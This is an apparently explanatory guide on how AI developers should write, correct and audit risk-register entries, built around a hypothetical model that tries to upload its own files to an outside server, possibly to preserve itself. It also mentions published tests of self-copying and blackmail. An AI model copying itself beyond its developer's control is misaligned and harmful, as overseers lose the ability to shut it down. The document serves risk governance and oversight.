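An entry should start with the mechanism. The risk statement template in NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) begins with an existing condition, followed by a possible departure from the plan, what the departure would affect, and the consequence. In the self-copying example, the condition is that the model can reach outside networks. The model might send its files to a server the company doesn't control, the company might be unable to shut the copy down, and people might die.

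The original entry goes straight from the copy to mass casualties, leaving out the steps in between. Before anyone dies, the upload has to succeed, the copy has to find enough computing power to run, and it has to stay hidden long enough to do something dangerous. If the entry lists these steps, an engineer can look for a safeguard at each one, and a juror can see how much separates one attempted upload from a catastrophe.

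The next step is to separate what staff observed from what they think it means. Staff observed the model trying to upload its files, and the entry should give the date, the model version, the number of test runs and the location of the logs. The model may have wanted to survive, or it may have misread an instruction. Both explanations are conjecture, and the entry should include them and label them as such. Conjecture is most of the reason for concern about a speculative risk, and without it a reader may wonder why anyone opened the entry.

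List the unknowns separately, each with a way of finding out or a note that nobody has thought of one.

The likelihood field should contain a range, or "not estimable" and the reason. Some forms make this difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI provider that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as that range suggests, a hazard with the worst severity and observability scores anywhere from 16 to 64, depending on its unknown likelihood. The writer should enter the whole range instead of a number in the middle.

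Engineers may still be able to estimate the likelihood of part of the chain of events. For deliberate threats such as hacking, where nobody can say how often attacks will occur, NASA recommends a "conditional likelihood", in which staff assume that the threat is present and estimate how likely it is to cause harm. A developer could likewise assume that its model tries to copy itself and test whether the network controls stop it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a hazard log for AI systems, similarly favors estimating the probability of a hazard given a particular input.

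If engineers correct the badly worded instruction and repeat the test 300 times without another attempted upload, they can be about 95% confident that the model attempts an upload in fewer than 1% of such runs (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs). This figure belongs in the entry, but the overall likelihood remains "not estimable" because the model may behave differently in real use or may recognise that it is in a test.

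The entry also needs an owner. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ambiguous decision authority as a source of risk. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that different people usually control the safeguards against a hazard, so it assigns an owner to each safeguard and keeps one delegated authority responsible overall. The self-copying entry needs to name one person responsible for the decision, and others responsible for the network controls and the repeat test.

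A defensible entry also records what the company decided, when and why. NASA managers have six options, which do not include "None agreed": they can accept the risk, mitigate it, close the entry, watch for a stated event, research the risk further, or pass the decision up a level.

Finally, the entry should include a review date and specify a result that would reopen the decision sooner. Without such a result, new evidence may sit unread until the review date, but the date is still needed because nobody may otherwise look at the entry again. In US military projects, someone must formally accept a hazard again if it proves riskier than staff first assessed, according to AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life Cycle Risk*.

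### Three versions of the self-copying entry

An alarmed engineer might post this in a work chat and get no reply: "The model is trying to escape and we're all just watching. People are going to die."

A nervous manager might put this in the register instead: "Models may show unexpected behaviour in some network configurations. Teams will monitor as appropriate."

A full entry, with invented details, might look like this:

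| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | A research model with outside network access uploads its own files, and a copy runs where we cannot shut it down |
| Evidence | On 3 March, in one of 40 test runs, the model tried to upload its files to an outside server. The test environment blocked it |
| Conjecture | The model may have been trying to preserve itself, or may have misread an instruction to back up project files |
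| Severity | Extreme: mass casualties possible if a copy stays hidden and gains the means to cause them. We have no evidence on these later steps |
| Unknown | Whether the model would do this under a clearer instruction (repeat test), whether our network controls would stop it (simulated upload), and whether a copy could run elsewhere (no test yet) |
| Likelihood | Not estimable: one result with two explanations, and no past incidents to count |
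| Decision | 6 March: mitigate. Limit the model to approved servers today and run the test 300 more times. This delays one project by three weeks. We rejected monitoring alone because an alert would come after the upload |
| Owners | Head of internal deployment (decision), network security lead (access), evaluation lead (tests) |
| Review | 3 April, or immediately if any model attempts another upload |

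| Reader | Alarmed message | Vague sentence | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Learns that a colleague is frightened, but not which test caused it | Cannot tell which model or behaviour to examine | Can repeat the test, check the network limits and challenge the reasoning |
| Plaintiff's lawyer | Can quote a warning of deaths that nobody answered | Has little to quote, but can compare it with the test log and ask why it is so vague | Can prove what the company knew and check whether it kept each promise |
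| Regulator | Can ask who read it and what they did | Cannot tell whether anyone assessed the risk, and can demand the underlying files | Can judge the decision and ask for the later test results |

The full entry gives the hospital's lawyer more facts than the other two entries do, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody cared. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, a guide to AI red teaming, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke expect opponents to look especially for tests that a company can't show it acted on. If the network lead never limits the model's access, the full entry could become the most damaging of the three, because it would record exactly what the company failed to do. Staff should therefore promise only work that has an owner and a budget.

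A vague entry protects the company in a lawsuit only if the test log and the testers' memories are vague too. It also gives engineers nothing specific to act on, which makes the accident that would lead to a lawsuit more likely.

If an engineer has already posted an alarmed message about a test, a manager should reply to it, open a full entry and link the two, rather than delete the message. The engineer may be right about the danger even if the message exaggerates what the test proved.

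The full entry lists a three-week delay as the downside of the precaution and omits the kind of comparison between money and lives that Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for making. The omission conceals nothing, because the company has no probability from which to calculate such a comparison.

### Recording a decision to proceed

Suppose the project can't work without wide network access, and nobody can build a monitor that would catch an upload in time. The company can always stop using the model, so it is rarely accurate to write that no action is available, though the owner may be tempted to. Kierans and colleagues cite a NIST suggestion to prepare a plan for halting AI systems whose risks are unacceptable, and they want developers to document the reasons for their trade-offs. The owner should therefore list stopping among the options and explain why the company rejected it.

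Safety engineers call the risk left after all safeguards "residual risk". In Britain, the usual standard is that it must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Except in unusual circumstances, the Ministry of Defence doesn't allow equipment into use until someone has formally declared that its risks meet this standard. NASA managers can't accept a safety risk until there is a finding that staff have done everything practical to remove or reduce it.

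A developer can copy the procedure more easily than the standard. Nobody can say whether a precaution is too burdensome for the risk it removes if the size of that risk is unknown. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements. The developer therefore has to write its own rule for which risks it will accept, preferably before it has a particular model to defend.

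When NASA accepts a risk, the record must contain the reasons, the assumptions, the criteria that allowed the acceptance, and how often staff will recheck the assumptions. For the self-copying model, the decision might read:

> We will keep using the model with outside access until 1 June. Limiting its access or stopping it would end the project. The project is developing a test for hidden faults in other models, and we have no substitute for it. We assume that the instruction caused the attempted upload, and that our logs would show another attempt within an hour. We will recheck both assumptions every two weeks and stop the model the same day if either proves wrong.

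A critic could attack the first assumption because the company has one ambiguous result and is relying on the more convenient explanation of it. But a safety reviewer could make the same criticism in March, while the company can still change its decision.

NASA makes one named manager responsible for accepting a risk, because responsibility is harder to assign if a committee signs. A technical authority must also sign to confirm that the case is sound, that the manager has the power to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. NASA appoints and funds these authorities separately from the projects they check (NASA, 2023). If the technical authority disagrees, the decision goes up a level, and even if it agrees, the manager must report the acceptance to the next level.

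NASA also gives people in danger a say in whether to accept the risk, usually through an official representative. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* describes a similar rule in US military projects, where a representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a "serious" or "high" risk. Only the head of NASA can consent to a risk on behalf of the general public. By analogy, a developer's chief executive should sign for a possible mass-casualty event, and the head of safety should sign separately. The analogy is imperfect because NASA's head is a public official, while a chief executive can take responsibility for the decision but has no authority to consent for the hospital's patients.

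The company's lawyers may prefer that a junior employee sign the entry, because senior approval makes punitive damages easier to win in California. But if the chief executive signs it, someone with the power to stop the project has had to consider the risk.

An open entry that gives no reason puts the company in the worst position. NASA treats a decision to continue past a project milestone as formal acceptance of the outstanding risks, even if nobody describes it that way. Likewise, a developer that keeps running the model while the entry reads "none agreed" has accepted the risk in practice. It can't deny that it knew, and it has no evidence that anyone weighed the options. The hospital's lawyer can then suggest a reason, probably money. A new engineer who opens the file can't tell whether colleagues looked for a solution and failed or simply forgot.

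A jury may not accept the reason a company gives, just as one rejected Ford's reason for delaying safer fuel tanks. But Ford had a cheap remedy available, while the team that recorded the self-copying risk would have to explain why it continued without a remedy.

Accepted risks can also add up, so NASA tracks their combined effect. A developer can't calculate that effect without probabilities, but it can check whether its acceptances share an assumption. If five acceptances all depend on the same access logs, a fault in the logs undermines all five. NASA doesn't want the full procedure used for every minor risk. Similarly, a developer could write one acceptance for several imagined catastrophes that begin with the same unauthorised upload.

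### Correcting an entry without concealing the risk

Lawyers and managers will sometimes ask an engineer to change an entry. The change may correct the entry or conceal something a safety reader needs. One way to tell is to ask whether an engineer who saw only the new version would run the same follow-up test with the same urgency.

| Original wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The model tried to escape" | "In one of 40 runs, the model tried to upload its files. We do not know why" | Correction: drops a motive that nobody has established and keeps the event |
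| "We were negligent to allow outside access" | "The model had outside access from 10 January to 6 March" | Correction: gives the facts in place of a legal opinion |
| "Mass casualties possible" | "Adverse outcomes possible" | Concealment: makes the test look much less urgent |
| "The model tried to upload its files on 3 March" | No mention of the test | Concealment: leaves the next engineer unaware of the result |

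GM's list of words to avoid fails this test because it covered accurate terms as well as lurid ones.

An editor's motive is a poor guide to whether an edit is accurate. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit may suggest a fair correction, and an engineer may weaken an entry to avoid an argument with a manager. Motive can still matter in court, as it did in the District of Columbia's case against Meta.

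Some details need to be restricted. If an entry explains how a model could get past the company's network controls, its owner can move that explanation to a file with limited access. The main entry should still describe the danger and tell the engineers who need the file where to find it. Legal advice should go in a separate memo.

The company should keep earlier versions of each entry. NASA requires managers to be able to retrieve every archived version of their risk information. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, only the log's administrator can change entries, though other staff can read them. A developer can do both with ordinary software, and can also record the date of each change, who asked for it and why. For example, a company could publicly defend a change made because "The log does not show why the model did this."

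A plaintiff may obtain the most alarming wording of an entry as well as the corrected version. But the alarming wording is probably still in somebody's email anyway, and the company may need both versions to defend the edit.

### Recording a minority view

NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges that in some of the agency's accidents, people had technically sound objections that never reached the decision-makers. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* sets out the formal remedy, a memo that defines the issue, lists the facts both sides accept, and gives each side's position, reasons and recommendation. A representative of each view approves the memo before it goes to the next level of management. Merely preferring another option doesn't qualify as dissent, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*.

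The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2020) lets employees object to a document before a manager signs it. They explain their objection on a form that goes with the document to the person signing it. The agency tells them to be clear and brief, suggest solutions and avoid derogatory remarks. Managers must not blame them for any delay. A separate NRC procedure covers objections to positions the agency has already adopted. An AI developer would similarly need a way for employees to challenge a risk decision after the chief executive has signed it.

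In the self-copying entry, a dissent might read:

> Evaluation lead, 6 March: I think the model probably meant to copy itself, because it compressed the files first and nobody had asked it to. My colleagues think a backup could explain this. We agree that the cause is unproven. I recommend stopping the model until we have repeated the test.

The job title and the words "I think" show that this is one person's opinion. The dissent should have its own field, so that "probably meant to copy itself" doesn't appear under "Evidence" as if it were the company's finding. Phrases such as "some staff believe" are less useful, because a reader can't tell whom to ask or how many people agree. The decision-maker should reply directly below, giving reasons and accepting any part of the objection that is correct.

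Signing a dissent can be risky for the engineer, particularly now that a state has demanded the names of OpenAI staff who raised safety concerns. Giving only a job title offers little anonymity in a small team. The NRC forbids retaliation, but it revised its formal dissent process in 2020 partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals and the fear of speaking up, which suggests that the process hadn't removed the problem.

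A dissent procedure also does not ensure that anyone listens. *Stifling Dissent*, by the US government watchdog POGO, found few public cases in which an agency's dissent channel had changed policy. Some channels only tell leaders that a dissent exists, while others investigate it and reach a conclusion. A developer should choose a channel that investigates, and should require a manager above the original decision-maker to answer by a fixed date. If the model later escapes, the hospital's lawyer will certainly quote the evaluation lead's dissent, and the company will need that answer to show that someone with authority took the dissent seriously.

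## How to tell that risks have been left out

An auditor who finds a signed dissent in a risk register can ask what managers did about it. A register with no dissents and no mention of models copying themselves is harder to judge. The company may have looked for the danger and found nothing, nobody may have thought of it, or staff may have kept it out of writing. People who avoid writing something down usually leave traces elsewhere, such as a training slide, a chat setting or a test log, so auditors, board members and regulators have to look beyond the register.

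### What avoidance looks like

| Practice | What an outsider may notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody commissions a study | A proposal that never gets an answer | The team had more urgent work |
| Staff raise concerns only aloud | Regular safety meetings with no minutes, or "call me" in reply to a worrying message | Talking is quicker |
| Messages delete themselves | A short retention setting on a channel the safety team uses | A privacy policy that covers the whole company |
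| Staff copy in a lawyer without needing advice | A lawyer who never replies | Staff misunderstand privilege |
| Staff merge severe risks into a general heading | Several closed entries that point to "unexpected model behaviour" | The entries overlapped |

Lawyers openly recommend some of this. FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, the guide that Casper and colleagues quote, tells companies to encourage phone calls or meetings when employees have concerns about a product. It also advises them to deal promptly with any problem that a damaging document raises.

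Three lawyers who defend companies in product liability suits advise against using certain words and phrases in writing, including "injury", "risk" and "it costs too much to fix". Their article is hosted by the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers, which doesn't endorse their views. The lawyers also tell staff never to write that they would rather not put something in writing, so an auditor shouldn't expect to find a message explaining why a risk was left out.

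The same article warns against writing too little. It describes a supply dispute in which the lawyers' client had kept few notes of its meetings. By the time of the lawsuit, many key employees had left and the rest had forgotten the details. *Did We Say That?*, in the magazine ACC Docket, adds that copying a lawyer on an email does not make it privileged. ASIS International (2023), an association of security managers, published a suggestion to describe harassment complaints in "specifically vague" terms, but also warned that deleting messages can hurt a company more than their contents would.

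Much of the advice companies give staff about writing is sensible for everyday email, such as sticking to facts, labelling opinions and leaving out jokes. It does more harm to a record of speculative risks, because ACC Docket's list of things to avoid includes speculation. An auditor should ask for the company's training slides on writing, and ask whether safety staff are exempt from any of the rules.

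### What the courts found at Google

Google followed this kind of advice for about 15 years. In 2008 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, sent staff a memo warning that others might use their frank documents against the company. The memo also announced that Google would keep some chats for less time, according to *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025), a critic's account based on court filings. Google deleted chats after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that Google continued to do so after being told to preserve evidence for the government's antitrust investigation.

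Google's "Communicate with Care" training told employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects. The company also advised them to avoid terms such as "market share" and metaphors about war or sport. In its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022), the Justice Department accused Google of using privilege to hide ordinary business documents. Google (2022) called the allegations baseless and argued that a request for legal advice can be privileged even if the lawyer never answers. But its outside lawyers had withheld tens of thousands of records that turned out not to be privileged, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential.

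Three federal judges criticised Google for failing to preserve chats. One of them, James Donato, heard Epic Games' suit against Google and found that the company had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant chats (Northern District of California, 2024). Jurors in that case were free to hold the missing chats against Google. Epic won on all 11 counts in December 2023 (The Irish Times, *How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment*, 2024), and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result (Judge McKeown, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, 2025).

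In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. He wrote that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", but he imposed no sanction because a sanction would not have changed his decision. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema also ruled against Google without imposing a sanction, in a case about online advertising. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) quotes her view that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable".

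Judges Mehta and Brinkema could rule against Google without the missing chats because other evidence was enough. In a case about a speculative risk, a missing message might be the only evidence. Google's habits became known mainly because the memo, the training material and the chat settings survived, so an auditor should ask for these kinds of evidence first.

### Five checks, in order

Before asking any questions, the auditor should obtain a copy of the risk register with its full edit history, so that nobody can revise the entries first.

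An auditor can compare the risk register with what the company tells outsiders, by listing every danger named in its public warnings, system cards, incident reports and prospectus and looking for each one in the register. Searching by how the harm would happen works better than searching by keyword, because an engineer may write "weight exfiltration" where a lawyer writes "replicated". If a danger is missing from the register, someone at the company still thought it worth mentioning to outsiders, but safety staff may not have known of any evidence for it, since lawyers borrow warnings from other companies' filings and chief executives talk about the industry in general. The missing entry may also be in another team's log. This check can't find a danger that the company has left out of its statements to outsiders as well.

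To find risks missing from the register, an auditor has to start from test results and trace them to entries. Checking the evidence behind existing entries shows only whether those entries are sound. The auditor should sample from the computer records of test runs, because the safety team's own list of tests may also have gaps.

Suppose that 1,000 test results were worrying enough to need an entry in the risk register, and 5% of them never got one. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing results. If only one result is missing, the chance falls to 6%. Because a random sample would usually miss a single suppressed result about a catastrophic risk, the auditor should also ask an expert who hasn't seen the register to pick out the strangest results. A result without an entry may have an innocent explanation, such as a bug in the test, but someone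 should have recorded it. Both checks are limited to tests that the company actually ran.

**Separate interviews with staff** are the best way to learn about studies that never happened and warnings that people gave only aloud. Brundage and colleagues say auditors' access should include staff interviews and governance records. The auditor can usefully ask which danger worries each person most, whether it is in the register, what study they wanted and didn't get, and whether anyone has asked them to move a conversation off chat. The auditor should ask about events and not about legal advice, because the company could lose its legal privilege if staff tell an outsider what a lawyer said.

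People misremember, hold grudges and repeat rumours, so it matters whether they saw what they describe. Two engineers who independently describe the same unrecorded test are more convincing than ten who say only that management hides things. An interviewer may also find that staff habitually keep quiet even though nobody seems to have told them to, as at GM.

Suspicious edits and closures include a severity rating lowered without a new test, a batch of entries closed just before a product launch or share sale, and a severe risk merged into a milder one. All of these can be honest. Teams tidy their registers before a launch because that is when managers read them, and an engineer may have overstated the risk in the first version. The edit history shows what changed and when, but often not why, and it doesn't include entries that someone talked an engineer out of writing.

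An auditor can look for missing risks by comparing a company's register with those of similar developers. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers, but when they surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025, none had such a rule. An auditor can start with published frameworks and the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. A regulator that receives confidential reports from several developers can make a much better comparison. If four of them list sabotage of safety research and the fifth doesn't, the fifth should explain why. It may not let its models do that work. Comparison won't reveal a risk that every developer left out, whether because they all missed it or because their lawyers all gave the same advice.

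Even an auditor who carries out all five checks can't certify that a register is complete. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and don't think the top two are feasible yet. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report which records and people the company made available, and which it refused.

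### A risk in the prospectus but not in the register

Suppose the engineer in the self-copying example never got a separate entry into the register. The developer's prospectus warns that its models "could copy themselves to systems we do not control". An auditor searches the register's 212 entries and finds none about self-copying. The closest is number 88, "Unexpected behaviour in agent tests", rated "moderate" in severity.

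The auditor first asks where the sentence in the prospectus came from. The company's outside lawyers say they adapted it from another developer's filing. That is plausible, so the warning alone doesn't prove that anyone at the company had seen a model try this.

The test records show a run on 3 March in which a model tried to upload its own files. The engineer who ran the test says in an interview that she drafted an entry with a severity of "extreme" and that her manager asked her to merge it into entry 88. The edit history confirms that she wrote the draft on 5 March and merged it the next day. Nobody ran another test between the draft and the merge.

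The manager says he always merges results from the same set of tests. The auditor checks and finds that he merged nine others that spring, all of them minor.

These facts show that the register leaves out a danger for which the company had some evidence, and that the merger made the danger look less serious. The manager may have been thinking about lawsuits, or he may have merged the entries out of a habit that suited every result but this one. The auditor can recommend a separate entry with the original severity whatever the manager's motive was. To accuse the company of concealment, a regulator would need more evidence, such as a second witness or a message from the manager.

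If the test records and interviews had contained no evidence of the danger, the mismatch would be much less worrying. The company could fix it by briefly recording that it has warned investors of the danger in general terms, that no test has shown it, and which test would reveal it.

### Whether frontier developers have done this

There is no publicly documented case of a frontier developer leaving a speculative catastrophic risk out of its internal records for legal reasons. Casper and colleagues base their argument about suppression on incentives, legal advice and the Ford Pinto case, not on a known omission from an AI developer's records.

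The court findings against Google are the most relevant to AI risk records, because Google owns Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier AI developers. But those cases concerned competition law, and nobody has shown that DeepMind's safety researchers avoid writing about catastrophic risks. The dispute over Meta's edited research concerns teenagers on social media.

Some developers publish a lot about severe risks, which is evidence against deliberate omission. OpenAI published a system card that covers self-copying and the company's own weak monitoring, and Anthropic published its blackmail test and a long list of risk factors. Lawyers trying to keep any mention of catastrophe out of writing would probably not have approved these. Staff also seem to write freely in private, judging by the blunt messages that publishers obtained from Microsoft and OpenAI in their copyright case.

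This makes it unlikely that the developers that publish most are suppressing these risks wholesale. It is weak evidence about developers that publish less, or about individual findings. A company can discuss self-copying at length and still leave out the one test in which a model nearly copied itself. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

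No company is known to have left risks out of its records, but this is weak evidence that none has, because until the summer of 2026 hardly anyone with the legal power to demand these records had asked for them. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI could provide the first real test, if the results become public.

### Protection for staff who report an omission

Employees are the people most likely to reveal an omission. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went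 public after other routes had failed.

They also asked companies to stop forbidding criticism. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. An auditor who wants to interview former staff should check what those staff have signed.

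California's frontier AI law has since met some of the letter's demands. It bans retaliation, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who makes a report every month, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality.

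US federal law also protects employees of a listed developer who report an omission to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, if they reasonably believe it misleads shareholders. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million, and it forbids agreements that stop people from contacting it. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and, in some emergencies, people who go straight to the public.

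A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States who report serious dangers as well as legal violations. Until a similar law passes, an employee may be safer reporting that a risk was left out of the record than reporting the risk itself. For example, one ambiguous test result may not meet California's standard for reporting a danger. But if the company's published framework promises to record such results and a manager removed this one, an engineer can report a suspected breach of California's law without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.
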